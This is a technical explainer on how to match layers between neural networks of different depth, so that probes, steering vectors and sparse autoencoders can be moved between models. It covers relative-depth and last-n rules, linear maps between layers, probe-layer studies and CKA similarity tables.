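# Matching layers between neural networks of different depth

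## What it means for two layers to correspond

Layer matching is the problem of deciding which layer of one neural network corresponds to a given layer of another. The problem arises because most findings about the inside of a network hold at one particular layer. Suppose a researcher trains a small classifier on the internal activity at layer 12 of a 24-layer language model and finds that it detects wrong answers. If a newer model has 40 layers, layer 12 may be the wrong layer to try. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) write that such tools depend on the activity of the model they came from and do not transfer directly to a successor or a competitor, and that new models come out so often that rebuilding the tools each time gets expensive.

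### Layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. A stack of layers then updates those numbers, and a final step converts the result into probabilities for the next token. One layer is a whole transformer block, made up of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately. The nearest equivalent in an image network is one convolutional stage.

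Both halves of a layer add to the token's vector and leave what was there in place. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write layer $l$ as four steps:

$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Here Norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and $h_0$ is the embedding. The vector $h_l$ is the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The values of $h_l$ on a particular input are the activations at that point.

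### Why two networks share no coordinates

The width of the stream is the number of values it holds per token, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, two sizes of one open model family from Google, have widths of 2,304 and 3,584. Because these widths differ, a vector from one model's stream can't be added to a vector from the other's, and the two have no dot product.

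Even when two models have the same width, their coordinates need not correspond. Every layer gets its input from the residual stream through one matrix multiplication and adds its output through another. Rotating the whole stream, and rotating all those matrices to compensate, changes the number in every coordinate but leaves the model's behaviour identical. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a real model. They first replaced its normalisation step with one that treats all directions alike, then applied a random rotation to every matrix that connects to the stream. On average, the loss rose very slightly, by much less than it differs between two training runs with different random seeds.

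Training makes some coordinates behave differently from others. In a model with a stream 1,280 wide, researchers found 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer that sometimes took extreme values, which should not happen if coordinates were arbitrary. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the training algorithm, because it adjusts each weight separately. But this is no reason to expect coordinate 500 in one model to mean the same thing as coordinate 500 in another.

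### Three tools that belong to a layer

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. A linear probe computes the score $w \cdot h_l + c$, where the vector $w$ and the number $c$ are learned from labelled examples, and predicts that the property is present when the score is above zero. Since $w$ has as many entries as $h_l$, the probe cannot run on a model of another width. It can run on a different model of the same width, but its output is noise because $w$ is a direction in the first model's coordinates.

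A steering vector changes behaviour. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, built vectors that make a model reply in another language. They took the mean activation over tokens in the target language, subtracted the mean over English tokens, and scaled the difference to length one:

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{English}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{English}} \rVert}$$

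The simplest way to use $v$ is to replace $h_l$ with $h_l + \alpha v$ while the model generates text, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The right $\alpha$ depends on the layer, even within a single model. Csordás and colleagues found that the norm of the residual stream grows rapidly with depth in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, so a value of $\alpha$ that works at layer 20 may be far too weak at layer 60.

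The third tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features. A feature is a direction in activation space that responds to an identifiable property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Write the activation at the chosen layer as a row vector $x$ with $d$ entries. The encoder computes $M$ feature strengths, with $M$ much larger than $d$ (32,768 in some of the runs by Chen and colleagues), and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

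$$f(x) = \sigma(x W_e + b_e)$$

$$\hat{x} = f(x) W_d + b_d = \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, W_{d,i} + b_d$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero, for instance by keeping only the $k$ largest. Column $i$ of $W_e$ is the direction that detects feature $i$, and row $i$ of $W_d$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds back. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping few strengths above zero. All these directions come from activations at one layer, so the dictionary has no entries for what later layers add to the stream.

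### Geometry, function and content

The claim that two layers correspond can mean at least three things. It can be about *geometry*, meaning that the layers arrange the same inputs similarly, so sentences close together in one are close together in the other. It can be about *function*, meaning that one layer's activations can replace the other's after a simple map, such as a matrix multiplication plus a constant. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) phrase this as a question in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*: "can network B achieve its task using the representations of network A?" The claim can also be about *content*, meaning that both layers contain the same individual features.

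People easily confuse these claims because, in the ideal case, all of them hold. A made-up example shows how one can hold when another fails. Let $f$ be 1 when a text is in French and 0 when it is in English, and let $q$ be 1 when the text is a question and 0 otherwise. One layer of model A holds only two numbers, $(10f, q)$, and the rest of A needs both to produce its answer. There are four possible inputs.

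Suppose the candidate layer in model B holds $(10f, 0)$. French and English texts sit 10 apart in both models, and the small gap between questions and statements barely affects the overall arrangement. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common score from 0 to 1 for how alike two layers arrange the same inputs, is above 0.999. But B's layer has lost $q$, and no map can recover it, so the rest of A would fail on every question. The two layers therefore nearly match in geometry but don't match in function. Csiszárik and colleagues point to a real case of the same kind from continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another. CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped drastically.

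Now let B's layer hold $(f, 10q)$. The features are the same, and multiplying the first number by 10 and dividing the second by 10 recovers A's activations exactly, so the layers match perfectly in function and content. But the geometry is different. Questions and statements are now far apart and the two languages are close together, so CKA falls to 0.02.

This second case is an instance of a general symmetry. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two weight matrices and no nonlinearity between them, so the output is $W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $Q W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden activations but not the output. They could therefore arrange the hidden activations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without hurting performance on the task. They also found that networks that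 keep working when noise disturbs their weights have much less freedom and must represent inputs in a way that reflects the task. This may be part of why geometric comparison works as often as it does.

The gap also appears in large trained networks. Csiszárik and colleagues joined an image classifier to itself through a linear connector and trained the connector to lower CKA while keeping accuracy high. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy, whereas pairs of separately trained networks of a similar type averaged 0.92 after a connector aligned them. A low CKA score is therefore weak evidence that two layers cannot replace each other.

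For the last case, let B's layer hold $(10t, q)$, where $t$ is 1 when the file has a French language tag. If every file in the test set is tagged correctly, the activations of A and B are identical, and the layers appear to match perfectly in both geometry and function. Their content still differs, because A's layer responds to French words and B's responds to the tag, so their activations will differ on a French file without a tag.

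A working connection between two layers does not establish that they share content. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) give an extreme example in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They used a trained linear connector to join the early layers of a network that had only seen patches of plain colour to the late layers of a network that recognises grey handwritten digits. The joined network sorted colour patches into ten classes with 100% accuracy, while the digit network scored 99.0% on its own digits. The connector only had to send ten clusters to ten outputs, and this kind of accidental success is probably less likely with a language model, which chooses among many thousands of tokens.

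Researchers use these terms differently. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) uses "functional" for comparisons of the networks' final outputs and "representational" for comparisons of intermediate activations, and warns that each gives only a partial view. This meaning of "functional" is broader than the one based on substituting one layer for another.

### Counting layers

Comparing layers requires knowing which vector a paper means by "layer 12". Most of the confusion comes from where the count starts and whether the vector is the residual stream before or after the block.

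The documentation for Hugging Face's *Transformers*, the most widely used software library for open models, defines a list called `hidden_states` with one entry for the embedding (entry 0) and one for the output of each layer, so a model with $L$ layers has $L + 1$ entries. Chen and colleagues instead take all activations before the layer's computation. The meaning of "layer" also varies. In the 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues often use it for the attention half or the MLP half, and call the pair a "residual block".

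The safest label is the number of blocks that have already added their output to the stream. It matches $h_l$ in the equations above and the position in `hidden_states`. For "layer 12" of a 24-layer model the conversions are:

| What the paper does | Blocks already applied | Fraction of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Counts blocks from 0, reads before the block | 12 | 0.500 |
| Counts blocks from 0, reads after the block | 13 | 0.542 |
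| Counts blocks from 1, reads before the block | 11 | 0.458 |
| Counts blocks from 1, reads after the block (the embedding is layer 0) | 12 | 0.500 |

So one label can refer to three different vectors. When their positions are scaled up to a 36-layer model, the extremes are three layers apart, at 16.5 and 19.5. An error of one block matters most in shallow models, since it is 17% of the depth of a 6-layer model and a little over 1% of the depth of an 80-layer one.

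### The practical question

Suppose a researcher has a finding at layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers. Where should she look for the same effect in a model with $M$ layers, and how could she tell if she had chosen badly?

Matching layers by relative depth, the obvious approach, can be far off. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports the layer at which a probe best separates test situations from real use. In Gemma 2, that layer lies at 0.885 of the depth in the 2B model, 0.976 in the 9B model and 0.304 in the 27B model. The 27B model has 46 layers, so the 2B result would predict a peak near layer 41, but the peak is at layer 14. Layer 41 may still be useful, because the peak's location can vary when a probe works about equally well at many layers. Even so, relative depth alone is a poor guide to the best layer for this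 property.

A layer in one model may also have no single counterpart in another. Sudakov and colleagues trained a network to rebuild each layer of one model from a weighted blend of another model's layers, over 42 ordered pairs of models. Each layer's blend used a band of neighbouring source layers, and restricting it to one layer made the match worse. Some of that loss is expected, because a blend can use information from several layers.

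When a transferred probe fails, the layer may be wrong, the map between the models may be bad, or the second model may not contain the feature. If labels are available, the cleanest check is to train a new probe at every layer of the second model and see which layer gives the best results. Without labels, one can at least refit the map at neighbouring and distant layers. If a distant layer works just as well, the evidence does not favour the chosen layer.

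In practice the work runs in roughly this order:

1. Take the layer at the same relative depth, $l/L$ of the way up, as a first guess.
2. Score every layer of one model against every layer of the other, to see whether the activations support the guess.
3. Turn that table of scores into an assignment, which may name one layer or a band of them.
4. Fit a linear map that translates activations from the one layer to the other.
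5. Join the early layers of one network to the late layers of the other through such a map, and measure how well the joined network performs.
6. Match individual features, to find out which of them both layers contain.
7. Carry the probe, steering vector or SAE across, and compare it with one built in the second model from scratch.
8. Decide whether the results support a claim about geometry, function or content.

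## Matching by relative depth

The simplest way to match layers is to keep the same fraction of the depth. Suppose model A has $L$ layers and model B has $M$, and a finding sits at the point in A where $l$ blocks have added their output to the residual stream. The rule is then

$$m = \text{round}\left(\frac{l \times M}{L}\right)$$

Matching by relative depth pairs layer 12 of a 24-layer model with layer 20 of a 40-layer model, because $12 \times 40 / 24 = 20$. It is a natural default because the calculation requires no data or activations. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), for example, describes linear maps from a small model's activations to a large model's. It pairs layers at similar relative depth because earlier work found that layers at different relative depths behave differently.

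The rule skips layers when B is deeper than A. Counting the embedding, a 24-layer model has 25 points where one can read the stream and a 40-layer model has 41, so 16 points in the deeper model get no partner. In the other direction, some layers of the deeper model share a partner. A round trip that starts in the shallower model always returns to the same layer, but one that starts in the deeper model may not. For example, layer 1 of the 40-layer model goes to layer 1 of the 24-layer model (0.6, rounded up), which goes back to layer 2 (1.67, rounded up).

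Some researchers divide by the number of layers minus one. Shen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer*, count blocks from 0 and use

$$m = \text{round}\left(\frac{l \times (M-1)}{L-1}\right)$$

This pairs the first block of one network with the first block of the other, and the last with the last. Before rounding, the two versions differ by $l(M-L)/(L(L-1))$, which grows to $M/L - 1$ at the last block. At that block, the difference is less than one layer for models of 24 and 40 layers, but four layers for models of 16 and 80.

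### Variants of the rule

A different approach is to count from the output end, so that the last layer goes with the last, the second-last with the second-last, and so on:

$$m = M - (L - l)$$

Last-$n$ matching, also called terminal alignment, pairs layers that are the same distance from the final layer. The argument for it is that the final layers of any language model prepare a prediction of the next token. It matches layer 12 of 24 to layer 28 of 40, whereas relative depth matches it to layer 20. For layer $l$ of an $L$-layer model matched to a deeper $M$-layer model, the two rules differ by $(M - L)(1 - l/L)$ layers. In this example the difference is 16 layers at the embedding, 8 halfway up and zero at the top, so the choice of rule matters most for findings in early layers. When matching from the deeper model to the shallower one, last-$n$ matching leaves the first layers unmatched.

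*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes a system that passes one language model's KV cache to another. The KV cache holds the keys and values that each attention layer stores for the tokens it has processed. The system's developers tried both matching by relative depth and terminal alignment. They chose terminal alignment, which was simpler and did slightly better in their experiments.

A third option keeps the first $e$ layers and the last $f$ layers one-to-one and stretches only the middle:

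$$m = e + (l - e)\,\frac{M - e - f}{L - e - f} \qquad \text{for } e \le l \le L - f$$

With $e = f = 4$, layer 12 of 24 still goes to layer 20 of 40, but layer 6 goes to layer 8, whereas plain relative depth gives layer 10. One reason to try this rule is that, in earlier work cited by Csordás and colleagues, models were sensitive to the removal of early and late layers but much less sensitive to the removal of middle layers. If the early layers do a fixed job, such as assembling word pieces into words, a deeper model may not need more layers for it. This is still a hypothesis, since none of the comparisons described below included such a rule.

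Matching layers by relative depth works clearly better than matching them by layer number, at least in one test. *BridgeKV* (2026) presents a system in which a large model reads the prompt and a small model writes the answer, so each layer of the small model needs a translated cache from some layer of the large one. The test used Llama 3.2 3B, with 28 layers, and Llama 3.2 1B, with 16, on questions about stories. Matching by layer number, which never uses the top 12 layers of the larger model, gave an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 53.8. A fixed offset gave 59.9, and relative depth rounded down gave 60.4. A learned blend of several layers around the relative-depth position did best, at 63.2.

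The half-point gap between the offset and relative depth is too small to mean much with only one pair of networks and one dataset. The gain from blending is larger, and it fits what Sudakov and colleagues found when they had a network learn its own mixture of source layers.

### The rule against published layer pairs

To match layers for feature transfer between two models, Chen and colleagues picked a layer in the smaller model arbitrarily and compared it with every layer of the larger one on a small sample of tokens. They scored each comparison with singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which keeps the directions along which each layer's activations vary most and measures how strongly the two sets correlate under the best linear combinations. They chose the larger model's layer with the highest average correlation.

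The table compares their choices with both rules. It also includes two illustrative pairs from *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025).

| Layer in model A | Model B | Relative depth gives | Last-$n$ gives | Published layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, 3 of 6 | Pythia-160m, 12 layers | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-2 small, 6 of 12 | GPT-2 medium, 24 layers | 12 | 18 | 10 |
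| Gemma 2 2B, 20 of 26 | Gemma 2 9B, 42 layers | 32 | 36 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 10 of 32 | Gemma 2 9B, 42 layers | 13 | 20 | 20 (illustration) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 30 of 32 | Gemma 2 9B, 42 layers | 39 | 40 | 40 (illustration) |

In the three pairs that Chen and colleagues measured, matching by relative depth is off by two, two and one layers, while last-$n$ matching is off by five, eight and three. Relative depth is therefore the better first guess for these pairs, although an error of two layers is a sixth of the depth of Pythia-160m.

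Both of the larger misses are for a layer exactly halfway up the smaller model, and in both the measured partner comes earlier than predicted. Three pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but Sudakov and colleagues saw something similar on a larger scale. Much of the weight in their learned layer mixtures lay close to the relative-depth line, but when the two models had different depths, the line curved into what they call a "belly" around the middle of the network. If this holds generally, relative depth is least reliable in the middle, where researchers often look for features. Pairs that included a Gemma model had a less clear correspondence and worse results, so the model family also matters.

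The last two rows of the table need more caution, because Wolfram and Schein chose those layers to show the nearest neighbours of one example text and do not present them as the best-matching layers. Last-$n$ matching reproduces both pairs exactly, but this is probably a coincidence, since the two models differ in depth by 10 layers and every layer in the illustration is a multiple of 10.

### Linear maps between every pair of layers

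Csordás and colleagues made the best-known direct test of relative depth while studying whether deep models use their depth well. They asked whether a deeper model performs new kinds of computation or spreads the same computation over more layers. If the deeper model did something new, they reasoned, a shallower model's activations should predict only about as many of its layers as the shallower model has, and predict the rest badly.

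They used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. The method needs two models that split text into the same tokens, so that each token has an activation in both. It also works best if neither model learned by imitating the other, since imitation could create a match that would not arise otherwise. They trained a separate linear map $f_{lm}$ from each layer $l$ of the small model to each layer $m$ of the large one, which makes $28 \times 48 = 1{,}344$ maps. For each map they measured the relative prediction error

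$$E(l, m) = \frac{\lVert h_m^{\text{14B}} - f_{lm}(h_l^{\text{1.5B}}) \rVert_2}{\lVert h_m^{\text{14B}} \rVert_2}$$

An error of 0 means a perfect prediction, and always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The norm grows with depth, so if the error were not divided by it, the late layers would appear to have the largest errors.

Csordás and colleagues plotted the errors as a grid and found the lowest ones along the diagonal, which means that layers at the same relative depth predicted each other best. Some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others. They conclude that the 14B model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the 1.5B model than one that does entirely new computations.

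The diagonal is good evidence for relative depth as a rule of thumb in this pair. The conclusion about computation is much less secure.

Part of the pattern would appear whatever the layers did, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring states are always similar. If each layer adds a vector one fifth as long as the stream, at right angles to everything already in it, states one layer apart have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and states five layers apart still have a similarity of 0.91. A map that predicts layer 24 well will therefore also predict layers 23 and 25 fairly well, so even a match specific to one layer would look like a broad band.

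The band may follow the diagonal because both models start from the same tokens and end by predicting the same next token. Any two models whose states changed gradually from input to prediction would show some diagonal structure, even if their intermediate steps differed. One could test this by predicting each layer of the larger model from only the first and last states of the smaller one. If the smaller model's middle layers predicted no better than those two states, the diagonal would be poor evidence that the models share intermediate steps.

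The error can also be low even when the larger model does a lot of new computation. The stream has 1,536 dimensions in the 1.5B model and 5,120 in the 14B model, so the output of a linear map from the smaller model covers at most 1,536 of the 5,120. Anything in the other dimensions counts as error. If the total error is low, the components in those dimensions must be short, but they can still matter, like the question feature in the previous section's made-up example.

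*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) shows that a good fit does not always carry over to performance. It describes linear maps between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct at several depths, fitted on about 1.55 million token pairs. Maps between middle layers fitted the training data almost perfectly. But when the target model's output step generated answers from the mapped activations, accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions was 0%. It stayed at zero up to three quarters of the depth and rose only in the last blocks.

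The 0% does not prove that the middle layers fail to correspond. If the mapped activations go straight to the output step and skip the target's remaining layers, even a perfect map would give poor predictions in the middle. Csordás and colleagues found that predictions read directly from the stream of Llama 3.1 70B start to approach the final prediction only around the middle of the network. The result does show that a very small fitting error is weak evidence that mapped activations will work for a particular task. A few coordinates with extreme values may account for most of each vector's length, and a map could then reach a low error by getting little more than those coordinates right.

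The third weakness is that Csordás and colleagues tested a single pair of models from one developer. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) adds some support for stretching. It describes transformers of different depths trained on the same artificial data, for which theory gives an ideal procedure with a known number of steps. The pattern of similarity across layers stayed qualitatively the same across depths, as if each model had spread the same steps over all its layers. A model below a minimum depth could not fit in all the steps, and its predictions would be worse. This is closer to a real test of stretching because the correct computation is known, but the task is far simpler than language.

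Csordás and colleagues found no sign that pretrained language models use more layers on harder problems. But in smaller models they trained from scratch on mathematics problems, later steps of a calculation did use later layers. If training can change where a computation happens, two models trained differently may perform the same computation at different relative depths.

### Relative depth against last-*n* in a working system

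Shen and colleagues compared the two main rules by measuring how well a pair of models answers questions. Their system has a large sender model that reads the prompt and a small receiver model that reads the same prompt and writes the answer. At each receiver layer $\ell$, a trained matrix $W_\ell$ converts the activation from the matched sender layer and adds it to the receiver's stream:

$$\tilde{h}_\ell^{R} = h_\ell^{R} + W_\ell\, h_{m(\ell)}^{S}$$

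The researchers kept both models frozen and trained only the matrices, using two methods. Supervised training adjusts the matrices so that the receiver reproduces given answers. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers that the receiver generates itself. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-1.7B as the receiver, with Qwen3-235B or Qwen3-8B as the sender.

| Sender and training | Layer rule | ARC-C | MMLU-Redux | Chemistry, answer only | Chemistry, with reasoning | GSM8K |
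|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235B, supervised | Relative depth | 89.25 | 77.22 | 79.05 | 50.18 | 82.52 |
| 235B, supervised | Last-$n$ | 95.56 | 82.90 | 78.57 | 57.80 | 85.63 |
| 8B, supervised | Relative depth | 87.54 | 70.31 | 76.67 | 41.61 | 82.98 |
| 8B, supervised | Last-$n$ | 89.85 | 71.29 | 52.86 | 38.69 | 83.62 |
| 235B, reinforcement | Relative depth | – | – | – | – | 89.35 |
| 235B, reinforcement | Last-$n$ | – | – | – | – | 86.50 |

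With supervised training, last-$n$ matching scores higher than relative-depth matching on science questions (ARC-C), general knowledge (MMLU-Redux) and school mathematics (GSM8K) for both senders. The chemistry results depend on the sender. With the 235B sender, the two methods differ by one question out of 210 on the answer-only version, but last-$n$ matching scores clearly higher when the receiver writes out its reasoning. With the 8B sender, relative-depth matching scores higher on both versions, by 50 questions on the answer-only version. With reinforcement learning, the GSM8K result reverses, and relative-depth matching scores almost three points higher.

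A second experiment used newer models, with Qwen3.5-122B as the sender and Qwen3.5-4B as the receiver, and trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. Plain relative depth reached 89.70% and last-$n$ reached 90.75%. These models mix full-attention layers, where each token can attend to all earlier ones, with linear-attention layers, which take less compute. When Shen and colleagues required every full-attention receiver layer to take its input from a full-attention sender layer, relative depth rose to 91.25%, above last-$n$. It also reached high accuracy sooner, with 91.25% after 30 training steps against 88.60% for last-$n$, but by the end of training the two were within half a point of each other. In models with mixed layer types, matching layer type may therefore matter as much as matching depth.

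These results measure how well a matching rule passes information between models, not which layers correspond. Qwen3-235B has 94 layers and Qwen3-1.7B has 28, so last-$n$ matching gives the receiver's first block activations from about 70% of the way up the sender. Those two points are unlikely to hold similar representations. Last-$n$ matching may work because the receiver gets heavily processed information early and has many layers left to use it. A rule that passes information well can therefore be a poor way to find the layer that represents a given feature.

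Some of the gains may not depend on the sender's information. In three controls, Shen and colleagues used a signal that was the same for every question, came from an unrelated question, or came from the receiver itself. In a fourth, they only trained the receiver. All four controls did about as well as the real system on GSM8K but much worse on Chemistry. The GSM8K comparison between the two layer rules may therefore reflect how easily the matrices train. The published pairs and the linear maps are more relevant evidence for someone who wants to move a probe.

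### Where probes work best in models of different sizes

Even if relative depth matched the overall activations perfectly, a particular finding could still appear at different relative depths in different models. A larger model might compute whether a statement is true relatively earlier than a small one does, or refine the answer over a larger fraction of its layers. The direct test is to train a probe for the same property at every layer of several models and compare the relative depths of the layers where the probes perform best.

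Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, did this for truth in all seven sizes of Qwen2.5. They used pairs of short factual statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the answer. They trained a linear probe on the last token at each layer, with 100,000 labelled examples.

In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) studied probes that detect hallucinations (wrong or unsupported answers) in three sizes of Qwen3. The table shows the median best layer over three question sets for probes that read the model after it has processed the answer. The last two columns show the layer each rule predicts from the best layer of the smallest model.

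| Property and model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth of best layer | Layers from the end | Relative depth predicts | Last-$n$ predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 16 | 0.67 | 8 | – | – |
| Truth, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 0.64 | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Truth, Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 27 | 0.75 | 9 | 24 | 28 |
| Truth, Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 19 | 0.68 | 9 | 19 | 20 |
| Truth, Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 31 | 0.65 | 17 | 32 | 40 |
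| Truth, Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 45 | 0.70 | 19 | 43 | 56 |
| Truth, Qwen2.5 72B | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 16 | 53 | 72 |
| Hallucination, Qwen3 0.6B | 28 | 19 | 0.68 | 9 | – | – |
| Hallucination, Qwen3 8B | 36 | 25 | 0.69 | 11 | 24 | 27 |
| Hallucination, Qwen3 32B | 64 | 57 | 0.89 | 7 | 43 | 55 |

For truth, relative depth works fairly well, missing by an average of three layers over the six larger models, compared with a little over five for last-$n$. Most of its error comes from the 72B model, where it falls 11 layers short. The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, so both rules predict the same best layer for each. The actual best layers differ by one, although the 7B model has about five times as many parameters.

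For hallucination, by contrast, the best layer moves from 68% of the depth in the smallest model to 89% in the largest, but stays between 7 and 11 layers from the end. Mrykhin and Malykh conclude that distance from the final layer is the steadier way to describe its position. Their probes that read the model before it writes its answer give similar results, with the best layers 9, 11 and 11 layers from the end.

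Three model sizes are little evidence for a rule, and the choice of question set moves the best layer at least as much as model size does. After the answer, the median best layer is 15 from the end for trivia questions, 9 for school mathematics and 3 for medical questions. Some of these positions are also close to arbitrary, because when a probe barely works at any layer, noise determines which layer scores best. On the medical questions, the linear probe for the 0.6B model scored 0.514 on AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where chance is 0.5.

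Other results for hallucination are even less regular. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports the best layers for seven models, ranging from the embedding to 85% of the depth. GPT-2 Small peaks at 9% and GPT-2 XL at 59%. Among the Pythia models, the 160M and 1.4B peak at 45% and 47%, which would support relative depth, but the 6.9B peaks at 25%. The 410M peaks at the embedding, which the paper describes as a possible error in how the activations were extracted. The best layer for evaluation awareness in Gemma 2, described in the previous section, shifts even more between model sizes.

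Comparing models by the position of their best layer can exaggerate these differences. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) includes a sweep over layers on 4,000 factual questions. At every tested depth from three eighths upwards, AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its highest value in the Llama and Qwen models and within 0.03 in the Gemma model. Two models with curves this flat could have their best layers at 40% and 90% of the depth, even though a probe at either position would work about equally well in both.

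The practical test of a predicted layer is how much accuracy it loses compared with the best layer. Wu and Wei's results give a partial measure of this loss. Reading the last layer, which is always too late for their truth probes, raised the probe error (one minus AUROC) by 0.084 in the 0.5B model but by only 0.018 in the 72B model. At the first layer, the error was between 0.40 and 0.48 in every model, close to chance. For truth, guessing too late is much safer than guessing far too early. Guessing late would be a bad choice for evaluation awareness if the early peak in Gemma 2 27B is real.

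These results are all about probes, so they do not show where a steering vector works best. A layer can contain information that a probe can read but that later layers hardly use.

### How many layers to search

The scatter suggests roughly how far to search around the predicted layer. Starting from the smallest Qwen2.5 model, a window of 15% of the depth on each side would have contained the best truth layer in all six larger models. Rounded up to whole layers, it would also have contained all three of Chen and colleagues' pairs. It would have missed the best layer for hallucination in Qwen3 32B after the answer, which needed 21%. Evaluation awareness in Gemma 2 would have needed a window nearly as large as the whole network.

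A reasonable default is therefore to search 15% of the model's depth on each side for a property that behaves like truth, and 20% or more for one that nobody has tracked across model sizes. In a 40-layer model, 15% is six layers each way, or 13 layers in total. In an 80-layer model, the total is 25. Because neighbouring layers are so similar, one can start by testing every third layer, which takes nine tests instead of 25, and then test the layers around the best one.

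A researcher fitting linear probes to labelled data can test every layer rather than a window of layers, because one pass through the model gives every layer's activations and each probe takes little compute to fit. A window is useful when testing each layer takes a lot of compute, as with training a sparse autoencoder or a stitch between two models. In either case, the researcher should choose the layer on one set of examples and report its accuracy on another, because the best of 25 noisy scores tends to be too high.

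Combining several layers is often better than picking one, if the method allows it. *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses three layers of the first model: the one matched by relative depth and the ones four layers before and after it. Combining neighbouring layers predicted the second model's own keys and values better than a single layer did. In a 40-layer model, four layers is 10% of the depth, which is close to the scatter in the truth results.

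Wu and Wei found that a probe reading every layer at once needs far more labels than a probe on a single layer. With 32 examples on Qwen2.5 72B, its AUROC was 0.28 lower than the single-layer probe's. It began to outperform the single-layer probe at 10,000 labels in the three largest models and at about 32,000 in the four smaller ones. With fewer labels, choosing a single layer is still worthwhile, and if the best layer found is at the edge of the window, the search should continue beyond it.

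## Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other

The next step is to test the guess from relative depth by running both models on the same inputs and scoring how similar each layer of model A is to each layer of model B. The scores form a similarity matrix, with one row per layer of A and one column per layer of B. If the two models go through similar stages in the same order, the highest scores run along a diagonal from the first layers to the last. The method requires no labels and, unlike the linear maps of Csordás and colleagues, no training.

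### Building the table

Wolfram and Schein used 2,048 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of mostly news articles, as inputs. Web text is a sensible default, but the table can change with the inputs, so anyone moving a probe between models should also build a table from the kind of text the probe works on.

The next step is to choose the token position. Two models often split a text into different tokens, so the 50th token in one may not match the 50th in the other. Wolfram and Schein used only the last token, where both models have read the whole text. Averaging over all the tokens also gives one vector per text. Comparing token by token gives far more data points, but both models must split text in the same way.

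The next step is to run each model once and store the activation after every layer. For a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the activations for 2,048 texts take about 2.7 gigabytes at two bytes per value. The activations need to come from the same point in the layer in both models, because otherwise the architecture can create a pattern in the table of similarities. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) compared the layers of a ResNet, an image network whose blocks add to a running total much as transformer layers do. Activations read after the addition resembled each other but not those read inside the blocks, which produced a grid in the table.

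Finally, score every pair of layers. Models with 32 and 80 layers have 2,560 pairs.

### Three ways to score a pair

Let $X$ hold the activations at one layer of model A for $n$ inputs, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. Let $Y$ hold the activations at one layer of model B for the same inputs. $X$ and $Y$ can have different numbers of columns. We subtract each column's mean from its entries.

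**Linear CKA** is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ means squaring every entry of a matrix, adding them up and taking the square root. The formula has a simpler reading. For each model, make a table of the dot products between every two inputs. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, so it is high when the same pairs of inputs are close together in both models.

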